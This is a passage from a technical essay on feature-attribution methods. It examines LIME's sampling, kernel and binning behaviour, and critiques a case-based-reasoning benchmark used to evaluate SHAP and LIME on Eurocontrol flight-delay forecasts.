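7. Fit a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, to the features that remain.

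For the flight-delay model, the 5,000 predictions LIME uses take up to 17.5 million comparisons, about a fortieth of what KernelSHAP needs with 100 background rows. LIME's explanation covers 10 of the 42 features.

The weight in step 5 comes from an exponential kernel:

$$\pi_x(z) = \sqrt{e^{-d^2/w^2}} = e^{-d^2/(2w^2)}, \qquad w = 0.75\sqrt{M}$$

$M$ is the number of features, $w$ is the kernel width, and $d$ is the distance between the two rows of zeros and ones, so $d^2$ is the number of features on which the row and the case are in different bins. A row that differs from the case on every feature still gets a weight of $e^{-8/9}$, or 0.41, however many features there are.

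That makes the default explanation much less local than LIME's name implies. If all 42 features of the flight-delay model were numeric, an average sampled row would share 10 or 11 bins with the case and have a weight of 0.51. About 95% of the rows would have weights between 0.46 and 0.58. The regression would therefore describe the ensemble's average behavior over the whole range of the data, and the case would affect the explanation mainly through the bins it falls in.

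LIME draws each feature separately, so the sampled rows also don't preserve correlations between features. A row can combine the distance of one flight with the duration of a second and the departure time of a third. Interventional SHAP has the same weakness, but it at least takes its unknown features from one real row at a time.

### What a coefficient means

With bins, a coefficient estimates how many minutes the forecast changes when the feature is in the case's bin instead of another bin. The case has a 1 on every feature, so each feature's contribution equals its coefficient. The intercept is the fitted forecast for a row that differs from the case on every selected feature. LIME uses this intercept as its base value, while SHAP uses the average prediction.

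If users turn binning off, LIME standardizes each feature by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation. This keeps a distance in kilometers from outweighing a duration in hours when LIME measures how close a row is to the case. The target stays in minutes, so each coefficient is in minutes per standard deviation of its feature. The roadmap in the LIME repository lists features on different scales as an obvious problem for reading regression explanations.

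Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, give the conversion to the original units. For feature $i$ with mean $\mu_i$, standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and LIME coefficient $\theta_i$,

$$\theta_i' = \frac{\theta_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \theta_0' = \theta_0 - \sum_i \frac{\mu_i\,\theta_i}{\sigma_i}$$

and the feature's contribution is $\theta_i' x_i$. Suppose flight distance has a mean of 1,000 km, a standard deviation of 500 km and a coefficient of 4. The rescaled coefficient is 0.008 minutes per kilometer, so a 300-kilometer flight gets a contribution of 2.4 minutes, and the intercept falls by 8.

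Standardizing the features changes the contribution of distance but not the forecast. The flight is 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, so distance contributes −5.6 minutes, and the intercept is unchanged. The earlier contribution of 2.4 minutes is relative to a flight of zero kilometers, while the −5.6 is relative to a flight of average length, which is closer to what a SHAP value measures. SelfExplainML's *LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation)* has the same problem in a worked example. The hour of day makes a large contribution at 11 a.m. before centering and a negligible one afterwards, because 11 a.m. is close to the average hour. The documentation of iml, an R package with its own version of LIME, advises against plotting raw coefficients of numeric features, since a negative coefficient raises the prediction when the feature's value is negative.

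### The two-feature example by hand

Suppose LIME cuts each feature of the two-feature example once, at zero. The case has a negative X1 and a positive X2. The outputs for the four combinations are 1.00 for the case itself, 2.00 when only X1 changes sign, 2.03 when only X2 does, and 2.03 when both do.

If all four sign combinations of X1 and X2 have equal weight, the coefficient of X1 is the mean output with a negative X1 minus the mean output with a positive X1, or 1.515 − 2.015 = −0.50. For X2 it is 1.50 − 2.03 = −0.53. The intercept is 2.28. The fitted value for the case is 2.28 − 0.50 − 0.53 = 1.25, but the model's prediction is 1.00.

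The missing 0.25 is a quarter of the interaction between the features. A negative X1 lowers the output by 1.00 when X2 is positive and has no effect when X2 is negative, so the interaction is −1.00. A linear model has only three parameters to match four outputs, and its best fit spreads the interaction evenly, with an error of 0.25 on each combination. The fit is too high for the case and for the combination that differs on both features, and too low for the other two. The formula $2.03 - 0.03z_2' - 1.00z_1'z_2'$ would match all four outputs, but nearly all of the features' effect in it comes from the interaction term, which an additive explanation cannot include.

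LIME also weights each combination by its distance from the case. With the default width for two features, 1.06, the case gets a weight of 1, the two combinations with one change get 0.641 each, and the combination with two changes gets 0.411. The gap is the size of the interaction divided by the sum of the inverse weights. That sum is 4 with equal weights and 1 + 1.56 + 1.56 + 2.43 = 6.55 with the distance weights, so the gap shrinks to 0.153.

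| Weighting | Intercept | X1 | X2 | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2.280 | −0.500 | −0.530 | 1.250 |
| Default kernel | 2.401 | −0.609 | −0.639 | 1.153 |
| Narrower kernel, width 0.5 | 2.806 | −0.881 | −0.911 | 1.014 |
| Default kernel, combinations drawn at training frequencies | 2.557 | −0.752 | −0.731 | 1.074 |

The last row is closest to what the library would do with two yes-or-no features, because each value is sampled as often as it occurs in the training data. That row ranks X1 first, as interventional SHAP does, while the other three rank X2 first.

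As the kernel narrows, the fitted value gets closer to 1.00, but the coefficients approach −1.00 and −1.03, the effects of changing one feature at a time, rather than a sensible division of the −0.74. Changing either feature removes the whole drop, so each is credited with all of it. The intercept has to rise towards 3.03 to compensate, although the model never outputs more than 2.03. A good local fit is therefore weak evidence that the attributions are sensible.

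### Steps, bins and distant leaves

Tree ensembles are hard to fit with a linear model because their output is flat inside each box and jumps at the edges. Suppose a model adds 10 minutes to the forecast for departures after 17:00, and the flight leaves at 15:00. A straight line fitted without bins to departures within one hour of 15:00 has a slope of zero. Within four hours the slope is 1.4 minutes per hour, and within eight hours it is 0.9. If the model also adds 30 minutes to departures before 9:00, the eight-hour slope becomes −0.35 minutes per hour, while the other two stay the same. A traveller could not learn from any of these slopes that the forecast jumps by 10 minutes at 17:00.

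Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

Binning avoids fitting slopes, but it works well only if the bin edges are near the splits that matter. In the two-feature example, 60% of the X1 values are negative, so the tree's split at zero is inside the third quartile bin, which runs from the 50th to the 75th percentile. A case with X1 just below zero and X2 well above zero has an output of 1.00, which would be 2.00 if X1 were slightly positive. Only about 40% of the third bin is negative, compared with two thirds of the other three bins combined, so the regression associates the third bin with a higher output. If the values are spread evenly, default LIME gives X1 a coefficient of about +0.2, which has the wrong sign, and fits roughly 1.6 for a case with an output of 1.00.

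A case with X1 just above zero falls in the same bin and gets the same explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that this makes local accuracy impossible in general. Cases that fall in the same bin for every feature get the same fitted value, up to sampling noise, but the ensemble's output may vary among them. If two flights in the same bins have forecasts 10 minutes apart, LIME's fitted value must be off by at least 5 minutes for one of them.

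Garreau and von Luxburg also worked out what LIME's coefficients converge to as the number of rows grows. For a wide kernel and $p$ equally likely bins per feature, the coefficient of feature $j$ is

$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\,\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x)\mid x_j \text{ in the case's bin}\bigr] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)]\Bigr)$$

With two bins this gives $2 \times (1.515 - 1.765) = -0.50$ for X1, which matches the hand calculation. In their analysis, the limiting coefficients are linear in the model, so the explanation of a boosted model is the sum of the explanations of its trees, scaled by the learning rate. A feature that no tree splits on gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. Both results assume that LIME keeps every feature instead of selecting ten.

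For trees they also derived an exact formula, which weights each leaf by how much of a bin it fills and how many features separate its bins from the case's. According to the formula, LIME can give a feature a large coefficient where the model is flat, if a distant leaf with a high output shares a bin with the case on that feature. In the two-feature example, changing X1 does not affect the output of 2.03 when both features are negative. LIME nevertheless gives X1 a coefficient of −0.50 with equal weights and −0.39 with the default kernel, because a negative X1 lowers the output on the other side of the X2 split. Interventional SHAP does this too. Garreau and von Luxburg expect the effect to be less visible with many features, because such shared bins are then less common.

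### Kernel widths, bins and random seeds

The sign of a LIME attribution can depend on the user's settings. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a kernel regression on a dataset of wines and explained one prediction with a range of kernel widths. The coefficient of one feature changed sign as the width grew. As the width approached zero, all the coefficients went to zero, partly because a very narrow kernel gives the other rows too little weight to outweigh the ridge penalty. According to the documentation of ELI5, another Python library with a version of LIME, changing the size of the neighborhood can produce the opposite explanation.

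The number of bins also matters. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear model with ten features, all spread evenly between −10 and 10. For a case near the middle, four bins gave clear coefficients, but five bins made all ten nearly zero. For a linear model, LIME's coefficient is the model's slope times the difference between the mean of the case's bin and the average mean of the other bins. With four bins, a value of 1 falls in the bin from 0 to 5, whose mean of 2.5 is 3.3 above the average of the others. With five bins, it falls in the bin from −2 to 2, whose mean of zero equals the average of the others. Carmichael and Scheirer worry that practitioners can adjust such settings until the explanations "look right".

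In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) explained logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost classifiers on 32 datasets. One of their scores, which runs from −1 to 1, measures whether the features with large attributions are also the ones that change the prediction when replaced. For cases that every model classified correctly, LIME averaged between −0.08 and 0.28, depending on how accurate the models were, and KernelSHAP between 0.28 and 0.57. LIME's scores also varied the most, with a standard deviation of 0.33, which Pereira and colleagues attribute to its sensitivity to settings such as kernel width.

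LIME's explanations changed less than KernelSHAP's when Pereira and colleagues altered the inputs slightly. The average change was between 0.12 and 0.45 for LIME and between 0.99 and 1.40 for KernelSHAP. I would not read much into this, since an explanation can be stable because it barely responds to the model. The study used only 200 rows and a kernel width of 0.1 on normalized features, so a row one standard deviation from the case has practically no weight. The library's default kernel width for ten features would be 2.4.

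Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, compared six methods' explanations of similar cases for decision trees and random forests. LIME was the least stable method on both families of synthetic data and on a census income dataset, but the most stable on German credit data. They also found that LIME overrated irrelevant features and advised against using it on data that contain them. This seems to contradict the theorem that unused features get zero. One possible reason is that some of their trees, trained on deliberately mislabeled data, split on the irrelevant feature, in which case LIME was right to give it some weight.

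Both benchmarks measured how explanations differ between similar inputs, not between random seeds. Garreau and von Luxburg, however, reran LIME 100 times on the same cases, and the coefficients scattered around the values their theory predicts. For a rough estimate of this scatter for flight delays, suppose the forecasts for the sampled rows vary around the linear fit with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. Each coefficient compares about 1,250 rows in the case's bin with 3,750 rows outside it, so its standard error is $20\sqrt{1/1250 + 1/3750}$, or 0.65 minutes. Features whose coefficients differ by less than a minute or so could easily swap ranks between runs. With 500 rows instead of 5,000, the standard error would be 2.1 minutes.

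### Remedies

Adding rows is the simplest way to reduce seed noise. Using four times as many rows halves the standard error but requires four times as many forecasts. Setting the library's `random_state` makes an explanation reproducible, but the result is still one random draw from the same distribution. The library also offers Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the rows more evenly over the range of each feature.

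Kernel width is harder to fix. Garreau and von Luxburg consider the default satisfactory and recommend a wide kernel to avoid the region where coefficients vanish or change sign. But the wider the kernel, the less local the explanation is to the case. They also suggest computing distances from the feature values instead of only counting bins, which would reduce the influence of distant leaves.

If LIME's quartile bin edges miss the trees' splits, users can switch to deciles or supply their own bins. An obvious choice for a boosted model would be the thresholds its trees use most, since the ensemble stores them. This works for the two-feature example, where one cut per feature is enough. But in an ensemble with hundreds of thresholds per feature, any short list of bins will still leave some splits inside a bin.

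Other implementations sample differently. The iml package uses rows from the original data, and ELI5 samples from an estimate of the data's density, so both should produce fewer impossible flights than independent draws do.

None of these changes lets a linear model represent an interaction, so some gap between the fitted value and the prediction will usually remain. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of how well the linear model fits the sampled rows. The library returns this as an R² score, along with the fitted value for the case. With the weights in the last row of the table, the R² is 0.85 and the fitted value is 1.07, compared with a prediction of 1.00. Ahmed and colleagues compared LIME's fitted values with the ensemble's predictions for flight delays.

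## Building the benchmark: a case-based model of flight delays

Ahmed and colleagues originally wanted to pair their XGBoost model of take-off delays with a case-based reasoning (CBR) model, which predicts by averaging the outcomes of the most similar past cases. Kenny and Keane had already built such pairs with neural networks and called them "twins". In these pairs, the CBR model takes its feature weights from the neural network, and the similar cases it finds serve as explanations. But when Ahmed and colleagues gave XGBoost's feature weights to their CBR model, it made smaller errors than XGBoost. They then dropped the twins and used the CBR model as the benchmark for judging SHAP and LIME.

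### The flight data and the XGBoost model

The data come from Eurocontrol, the organization that manages the flow of air traffic across Europe, and cover May to October 2019. The 42 features describe the flight plan, the progress of the aircraft's previous flight, air traffic restrictions, the weather and the date. The target is the take-off delay in minutes. Ahmed and colleagues trained XGBoost on 5,903,743 rows from May to August and tested it on 158,147 rows from the first five days of September and the first five of October. Every row dates from the six hours before the aircraft's estimated departure from its stand.

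They chose XGBoost's settings by comparing 288 combinations. In a 2025 sequel, the same group (Islam and colleagues) lists a grid of that size with the same winning settings. That grid covers two learning rates, four depths, three minimum leaf weights, two row-sampling fractions, two feature-sampling fractions and three numbers of trees. The winner had 500 trees, the most they tried, so a larger ensemble might have done better. The gain would probably have been small, because tuning lowered the mean absolute error (MAE, the average gap between forecast and actual delay) only from 10.02 minutes to 9.9.

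### Averaging three similar flights

To forecast a flight's delay, the CBR model finds the three most similar flights and averages their delays. Similarity depends on a weighted Euclidean distance, which in its usual form is

$$d(x,c) = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{42} w_j\,\delta_j^2}$$

where $x$ is the flight to predict, $c$ is a stored flight, and $w_j$ is XGBoost's global importance for feature $j$. For a numeric feature, $\delta_j$ is the difference between the two flights divided by the feature's range. For a category such as the airline, it is 0 if the two match and 1 if they don't.

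In an invented example, the aircraft's previous flight was 30 minutes late, two flights have left the airport late in the past hour, and there is no rain. These three features have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively. The incoming delay has a range of 180 minutes, and the count of late departures has a range of 20. A stored flight that differs only in its incoming delay is at a distance of 0.024 if that delay is 36 minutes and 0.236 if it is 90 minutes. A stored flight that differs only in rain is at 0.447, because a mismatch between categories always counts as a full range. Although rain has the smallest weight, a mismatch on it counts as much as a 114-minute difference in the incoming delay.

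If the three nearest flights left 9, 12 and 15 minutes late, the forecast is 12 minutes. A traveller can look up those three flights and judge whether they resemble their own. Another advantage, Ahmed and colleagues point out, is that an expert who thinks the incoming delay should count for more can raise its weight.

The accuracy figures on the 158,147 test rows favored the CBR model.

| | CBR | XGBoost |
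|---|---|---|
| MAE (minutes) | 5.88 | 9.22 |
| Standard deviation of the absolute error | 8.22 | 8.91 |
| Forecasts within 5 minutes | 64% | 38% |
| Forecasts within 2 minutes | 41% | 16% |

The 5.88 comes from the results table in the workshop version by Ahmed and colleagues. Their conclusion gives 5.82 without explaining the difference.

They also report errors for the 100,650 and 67,495 "most accurate" rows. On the smaller set, the MAE was 0.52 minutes for CBR and 2.72 for XGBoost. These seem to be each model's own best rows, since XGBoost's counts of forecasts within two and five minutes imply an average error of about 2.7 minutes for its best 67,495. If so, the subsets don't compare the two models on the same flights. The errors are also low because the rows were selected for accuracy.

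Ahmed and colleagues present the overall result as another case with no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. On their account, the most transparent model was also the most accurate. It qualifies as a benchmark for that reason, so it matters whether the comparison was fair.

### Leave-one-out and repeated flights

The two models were tested differently. XGBoost was trained on flights from May to August and tested on flights from September and October. Ahmed and colleagues scored the CBR model by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each row from all the others. Leaving a row out is only necessary if it is among the stored cases, so the other test rows were presumably stored too. If so, the CBR model could average the delays of other flights from the same few days, perhaps from the same airport in the same hour. Some of those flights would have taken off after the flight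 being predicted, so an airline using the model live would not yet know their delays.

Having several rows for one flight would be a worse problem, because the nearest stored case to a flight might then be a record of the same flight from a few minutes earlier that includes the outcome.

The Eurocontrol data make this possible. *Improving the Predictability of Take-off Times with Machine Learning* (Dalmau, Ballerini and colleagues, 2019) describes the message system that produces them. The system sends a new message whenever an event changes the information about a flight, so a flight can have many messages but only one actual take-off time. Features such as the departure airport and the airline stay the same across a flight's messages. Others, such as the expected turnaround time, change, but two messages sent ten minutes apart will usually have similar values. Dalmau and colleagues define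 the target as the actual take-off time minus the latest estimate, so two messages for the same flight have the same target unless the estimate changed between them. To train their own boosted trees, they kept only the last message for each flight before the moment of prediction.

Ahmed and colleagues don't mention a step like that. They write that an earlier study by Dalmau's group split the data into eight intervals by time to departure, whereas they pooled the whole six hours. Their row counts suggest that some flights appear more than once. Dalmau and colleagues quote a forecast of 16.2 million European flights in 2040, 57% more than in 2017, which implies about 28,000 flights a day in 2017. After cleaning, the training data have 48,000 rows a day, about 70% more. Summer is busier than the rest of the year and traffic grew between 2017 and 2019, but these effects are unlikely to explain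 the whole difference.

This is evidence about the training rows. The test set has only 15,800 rows a day, fewer than the number of daily flights, so Ahmed and colleagues must have sampled or filtered it without describing how. They may have kept one row per flight. The CBR errors look like a mixture of near-perfect matches and ordinary forecasts, with 41% within two minutes and 607 of more than 50 minutes, but flights that are truly alike could produce the same pattern. The published details don't show whether the CBR model ever retrieved a flight's own outcome, so a leak is possible but unproven.

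XGBoost's loss function may also have put it at a disadvantage. Ahmed and colleagues list six settings but no loss function, which suggests that they trained with the default, squared error. They judged the model by absolute error. Training on squared error pulls forecasts towards the mean, but the median gives the lowest absolute error. For four flights with delays of 0, 0, 4 and 36 minutes, forecasting the mean of 10 gives an MAE of 13, while forecasting the median of 2 gives 10. Dalmau and colleagues trained their models on absolute error directly. The CBR model also averages, so it has some of the same disadvantage.

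A fair comparison would let the CBR model retrieve only flights from May to August and would test on one row per flight. The CBR model might still do better, but until someone runs that comparison, the result of 5.82 against 9.22 is weak evidence against the trade-off. Even a better result in a fair comparison would need a caveat, because the CBR model got its weights from the ensemble.

### Turning the forecast into shares

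Three similar flights and 42 global weights are an explanation, but not one that can be compared directly with the attributions from SHAP or LIME. Ahmed and colleagues therefore built "additive CBR", which divides the CBR forecast among the features. They wanted shares $\phi_j$ that are proportional to the feature's value times its weight and that add up to the forecast $\hat y$. If $\phi_j = \gamma\, x_j w_j$, the sum condition fixes $\gamma$:

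$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \gamma\, x_j w_j = \hat y \quad\Rightarrow\quad \gamma = \frac{\hat y}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} x_j w_j}$$

For the invented flight, the products are 30 × 0.5 = 15, 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and 0. They sum to 15.6, so $\gamma$ is 12/15.6 = 0.77. The incoming delay gets 11.5 of the 12 minutes, the late departures get 0.5, and rain gets nothing.

If the incoming delay is recorded in hours instead, its value is 0.5, its product is 0.25, and the products sum to 0.85. The incoming delay then gets 3.5 minutes and the late departures get 8.5. The ranking reverses even though the flight, the weights, the neighbors and the forecast are unchanged.

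Scaling the features first would remove this dependence on units. The CBR model divides each difference by the feature's range when it measures distance, but neither Ahmed and colleagues nor Islam and colleagues describe any scaling in the additive step other than multiplication by $\gamma$. The 2025 study also criticizes LIME for standardizing its inputs, arguing that regression explanations should preserve the original proportions of the feature values. So the benchmark most likely uses raw values. Scaling by range would also be arbitrary, because the shares would then depend on the most extreme flights in the data.

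| Form of the incoming delay | Share of incoming delay | Share of late departures | Share of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 11.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hours | 3.5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Divided by range (longest delay 180 minutes) | 8.8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Divided by range (longest delay 360 minutes) | 7.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

*In the last two rows the count of late departures is also divided by its range, 20.*

Features with tiny weights can get large shares too. The inputs that Dalmau and colleagues describe include weather reports, which give visibility. Suppose visibility has a weight of 0.001 and is 10,000 meters on a clear day. Its product is 10, compared with 15 for the incoming delay, and additive CBR attributes 4.7 of the 12 minutes of delay to visibility. If visibility were measured in kilometers, with the same weight, its share would be less than a hundredth of a minute. Categorical features are a harder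 case of the same problem, because an airport has to be converted to a number before it can be multiplied by a weight, and neither study specifies which number.

Additive CBR also has no base value, so it divides up the whole forecast, whereas SHAP divides up the difference from the average forecast. Additive CBR always gives a feature with a value of zero a share of zero. If the incoming aircraft was exactly on time, its punctuality may be the main reason for a short forecast, and SHAP could give it a negative share, but additive CBR can't. When all the values are positive, every share has the same sign as the forecast, so the benchmark can't represent a flight on which bad weather adds delay and a long turnaround removes it.

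Negative values, such as early arrivals and temperatures below zero, cause stranger results. If the incoming aircraft was 10 minutes early and the forecast is still 12 minutes, the products are −5 and 0.6, their sum is −4.4, and $\gamma$ is −2.7. Additive CBR then attributes 13.6 minutes of delay to the early arrival. If the aircraft was 6 minutes early and there were 10 late departures, the products are −3 and 3, their sum is zero, and the shares are undefined. At 5.9 minutes early, the shares are −708 minutes for the incoming aircraft and +720 for the late departures, which add up to 12.

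The weights also share the weakness of global importance, which is sensitive to how the trees are arranged. In the two-feature example, X1 gets 79% of the importance from the X2-first tree but only 22% from the X1-first tree. Suppose the CBR model correctly predicts 1.00 for a case with X1 = −0.5 and X2 = 0.5. Additive CBR gives X1 a share of 1.36 and X2 a share of −0.36 with the weights from the X2-first tree, but −0.39 and 1.39 with those from the X1-first tree. Even if 500 trees steady the importances somewhat, this benchmark would still check SHAP against numbers that depend on the arrangement of the trees.

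Additive CBR would have a more basic problem even if someone fixed the units, the signs and the weights. The CBR forecast is the average delay of the three nearest flights, and the weights determine which flights are nearest. A feature's effect on the forecast depends on whether a different value would have brought in different neighbors, which value times weight does not measure. Additive CBR uses the three flights only through their average, and because $\gamma$ is the same for every feature, the feature ranking doesn't depend on the forecast at all, as long as $\gamma$ is positive. Two flights with the same feature values would get the same ranking even if the neighbors of one had left on time and those of the other had left two hours late. The CBR model is transparent, but additive CBR is a separate explanation added afterwards, and nobody has shown that it is faithful to the CBR model.

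Ahmed and colleagues themselves wrote that it was unclear whether additive CBR satisfies the "conservation principle", which Letzgus and colleagues had proposed for regression. The principle requires an explanation to stay in the unit of the prediction, so that the contributions still sum to it. Ahmed and colleagues therefore left open whether additive CBR is a valid benchmark, and called for a review of which models can properly be rescaled into additive form. They also questioned whether weights like those in CBR have any definite relation to the contributions in an additive explanation. The formula in their workshop version summed over all the rows as well as the features. They have since corrected it, and the shares now add up to the forecast. But this is weak evidence that the benchmark is valid, because any set of products would add up to the forecast once multiplied by the right $\gamma$.

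### The 2025 study and its synthetic flights

Islam and colleagues returned to additive CBR with more confidence, calling it a baseline that "faithfully reflects the model's decision logic" and testing it on synthetic flights. They made the synthetic data because operational data are often confidential, whereas researchers can share a synthetic dataset that behaves like the original.

Islam and colleagues started from 7,613,584 rows of real data and removed outliers and rows with missing values. They grouped the rest by density-based clustering, which finds regions where cases are packed closely together. They measured the similarity of cases with dynamic time warping, a distance that can match sequences running at different speeds. Three standard methods for choosing the number of clusters gave three different numbers. They chose six because it separated the clusters' average delays most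 clearly, and repeated the analysis with two and eight.

They drew 300 real flights at random from each of the six clusters as seeds and made 100 altered copies of each, which gave 180,000 rows. They added random noise with an average of zero to the continuous features and left categories such as the airport unchanged. They then gave the flights new delays, drawn at random from within the cluster's range. They trained on 144,000 rows and tested on the other 36,000.

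To check the synthetic data, they compared the distribution of each continuous feature with its distribution in the real data. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. The values ran from 0.05 to 0.24 and averaged about 0.10, compared with 0.20 for an earlier synthetic benchmark. Taken one at a time, then, the features are distributed fairly close to the way they are in the real data. But an explanation concerns the relation between the features and the delay, which the divergence doesn't measure.

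XGBoost's MAE on the synthetic test rows was 0.152 minutes, and additive CBR's was 0.167. Additive CBR makes the same forecasts as the CBR model, since it only divides them up. The two forecasts for a flight never differed by more than 1.22 minutes. Islam and colleagues consider this negligible and conclude that the models are functionally equivalent. The largest difference is about eight times XGBoost's MAE, although it is too small to matter to an airline.

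The CBR model lost its earlier lead, and the way the synthetic delays were generated can explain this almost exactly. If the delays in a cluster span $R$ minutes and every value is equally likely, whatever the features are, the best possible forecast is the midpoint, with an average error of $R/4$. A CBR model that averages three other random delays from the same cluster has an average error of $5R/18$, which is 11% higher. The observed gap between 0.152 and 0.167 is 10%. Both models may therefore have learned little more than which cluster a flight belongs to. In that case, their similar errors come from the random targets and are poor evidence that the two models use the features in the same way.

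By the same arithmetic, an average error of $R/4 = 0.152$ implies that a cluster's delays span only about 36 seconds on average, which is puzzling because real forecasts were off by more than nine minutes. The same group's *iXGB* (Islam, Ahmed and Begum, 2024), which presents a method for extracting rules from XGBoost, reports a similarly small MAE of 0.20 minutes on 1,000 flights from the Eurocontrol data. It used only five features, because XGBoost's error had stopped improving after the five most important ones. Neither publication explains the drop from 9.22 minutes. Perhaps the researchers had rescaled the delays or kept only a narrow band of them.

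### Consistent rankings and "ground truth"

Islam and colleagues justify additive CBR as a baseline mainly by its consistency. They reason that a good baseline should rank a feature near the top within each cluster if it ranks near the top for the whole dataset. Feature 34 ranked first overall for both additive CBR and XGBoost. Within the six clusters, additive CBR ranked it first in three, third in one and fourth in two, while XGBoost's own importances ranked it first in none. The paper also reports that changing the top-ranked features moved XGBoost's forecast more than changing the bottom-ranked ones.

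Additive CBR was almost certain to pass the consistency test because it uses the same 42 weights in every cluster, so its local rankings can differ only where the feature values do. XGBoost's importances had no such advantage, and Islam and colleagues don't explain how they computed them for a single cluster. If they retrained the model on each cluster, the targets within it were random and the importances would mostly reflect noise.

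Consistency is also a doubtful virtue in a local explanation. In the two-feature example, X1 matters only when X2 is positive, so a method that ranked X1 the same whether X2 was positive or negative would be consistent but would misdescribe one of the two groups.

Islam and colleagues use the phrase "ground-truth data" loosely in the title of their 2025 study. Their ground truth is the set of "behaviours" that the clusters capture, and they expect an explanation to be consistent with the behavior of the flight's cluster. The phrase usually means that the correct answers are known, because researchers wrote the formula that turns the features into the target and so know how much each feature contributed. The attributions that Islam and colleagues compare with SHAP and LIME come from additive CBR, which takes its weights from the XGBoost model that SHAP and LIME are explaining. The reference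 is therefore neither known in advance nor independent of the XGBoost model.

The synthetic data link each flight's cluster to a range of delays, so a correct explanation could credit the features that identify the cluster, although dozens of features may identify it equally well. Correctness can't have a stricter meaning because a flight's position within the range is drawn at random. The features don't cause that part of the delay, so no division of those minutes among them can be right or wrong.

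## Local accuracy: reproducing the model's prediction

Local accuracy can be checked without the CBR benchmark, because the explanation only has to match the ensemble's own forecast. Lundberg and Lee defined local accuracy as a property that an explanation either has or lacks, but Ahmed and colleagues measured it by degree. For each test flight, they added up the explanation's terms and took the absolute difference between the sum and XGBoost's forecast, then averaged the differences. This MAE does not depend on the actual delay, so an explanation can score perfectly on a forecast that was an hour off.

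LIME's R² measures the fit to all the altered rows, whereas local accuracy concerns only the case being explained. An explanation that sets the base value to the forecast and every attribution to zero matches the forecast exactly for the case, but fits the other rows no better than a constant. A regression can also fit the altered rows well and miss the case, because the case has little weight in the fit. With 1,000 rows and 42 numeric features, LIME's default kernel gives the case about 0.2% of the total weight.

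### The flight-delay results

Ahmed and colleagues ran KernelSHAP with its default settings and LIME with 1,000 samples, a fifth of the library's default. The table shows by how many minutes the explanations' sums differed from XGBoost's forecasts.

| | All 158,147 rows | 100,650 most accurate rows | 67,495 most accurate rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, average error | 0.0000033 | 0.0000011 | 0.00000062 |
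| SHAP, standard deviation | 0.0000043 | 0.00000079 | 0.00000040 |
| LIME, average error | 8.62 | 4.75 | 3.13 |
| LIME, standard deviation | 6.32 | 2.81 | 1.82 |

SHAP's average error on all rows is about 0.2 milliseconds of delay, which is what rounding would produce. XGBoost outputs 32-bit numbers, which are about 0.000002 apart between 16 and 32. The gaps are narrower for smaller numbers, so SHAP's error may shrink on the subsets simply because the most accurate forecasts tend to be of short delays.

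LIME's total differed from XGBoost's forecast by 8.62 minutes on average, almost as much as the forecast differed from the actual delay (9.22 minutes). On the smallest subset, LIME's error was 3.13 minutes and XGBoost's was 2.72. An error of 15 minutes was only one standard deviation above LIME's average error.

Ahmed and colleagues don't compare LIME with a baseline explanation that gives every feature zero and uses the average forecast as its base value. The baseline's error would be the average distance of the forecasts from their mean, which they don't report. If that distance were about 9 minutes, LIME would have done barely better than the baseline. The spread of the forecasts could also explain why LIME does better on the subsets, since a linear fit tends to make smaller errors when the forecasts are close together.

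Some of LIME's error may come from using so few rows. The case matches itself on all features, while an average altered row matches it on only a quarter of them, so the fitted value for the case is an extrapolation. For $k$ features in quartile bins and $n$ rows, its standard error is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+3k}{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the forecasts around the linear fit. If $\sigma$ is 20 minutes, 1,000 rows give a standard error of 3.5 minutes with ten features and 7.1 with all 42. With 5,000 rows these fall to 1.6 and 3.2. Ahmed and colleagues ranked all 42 features, so they may well have kept them all in the regression. More rows might then have reduced the 8.62 noticeably, though the interactions in the trees would still have left a gap.

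### Why SHAP's sum is exact

When someone learns three features in a fixed order, the credits in SHAP's rule add up to

$$[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)] + [v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})] + [v(\{1,2,3\}) - v(\{1,2\})]$$

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving $v(\{1,2,3\}) - v(\varnothing)$, the forecast minus the base value. Every order gives this total, so the average over all orders does too.

The intermediate values cancel out whatever they are. If a bug replaced them all with random numbers, the SHAP values would be meaningless but would still sum to the forecast. This is why the path-dependent, interventional and Eject attributions in the two-feature example could all sum to −0.74 while ranking the features differently. Sarpong and Commey note that methods with this property "pass trivially" when researchers use it as an evaluation metric.

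KernelSHAP samples coalitions instead of computing every one, but its constraint forces the feature shares to add up to the same total. Bias and variance in the sampled regression therefore don't affect that total. If sampling makes one feature's share 2 minutes too high, the other shares must together be 2 minutes too low.

A local accuracy check also can't detect a poor choice of background data. With a single background row in the two-feature example, X1 gets all the credit if both features are positive in that row, and X2 gets all of it if both are negative. Both explanations reproduce the prediction of 1.00 exactly, although they credit different features.

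Each SHAP explanation matches XGBoost's predicted delay for only one flight, and SHAP needs that prediction before it can build the explanation, so it cannot forecast a new flight on its own. Ahmed and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the SHAP explanation model "functionally equivalent" to XGBoost because it predicts the same delays.

### Making any attributions add up

Any list of attributions can be made locally accurate. Take arbitrary numbers $a_j$ for all the features except one, feature $k$, and give feature $k$ whatever is left:

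$$\phi_k = f(x) - \phi_0 - \sum_{j \neq k} a_j$$

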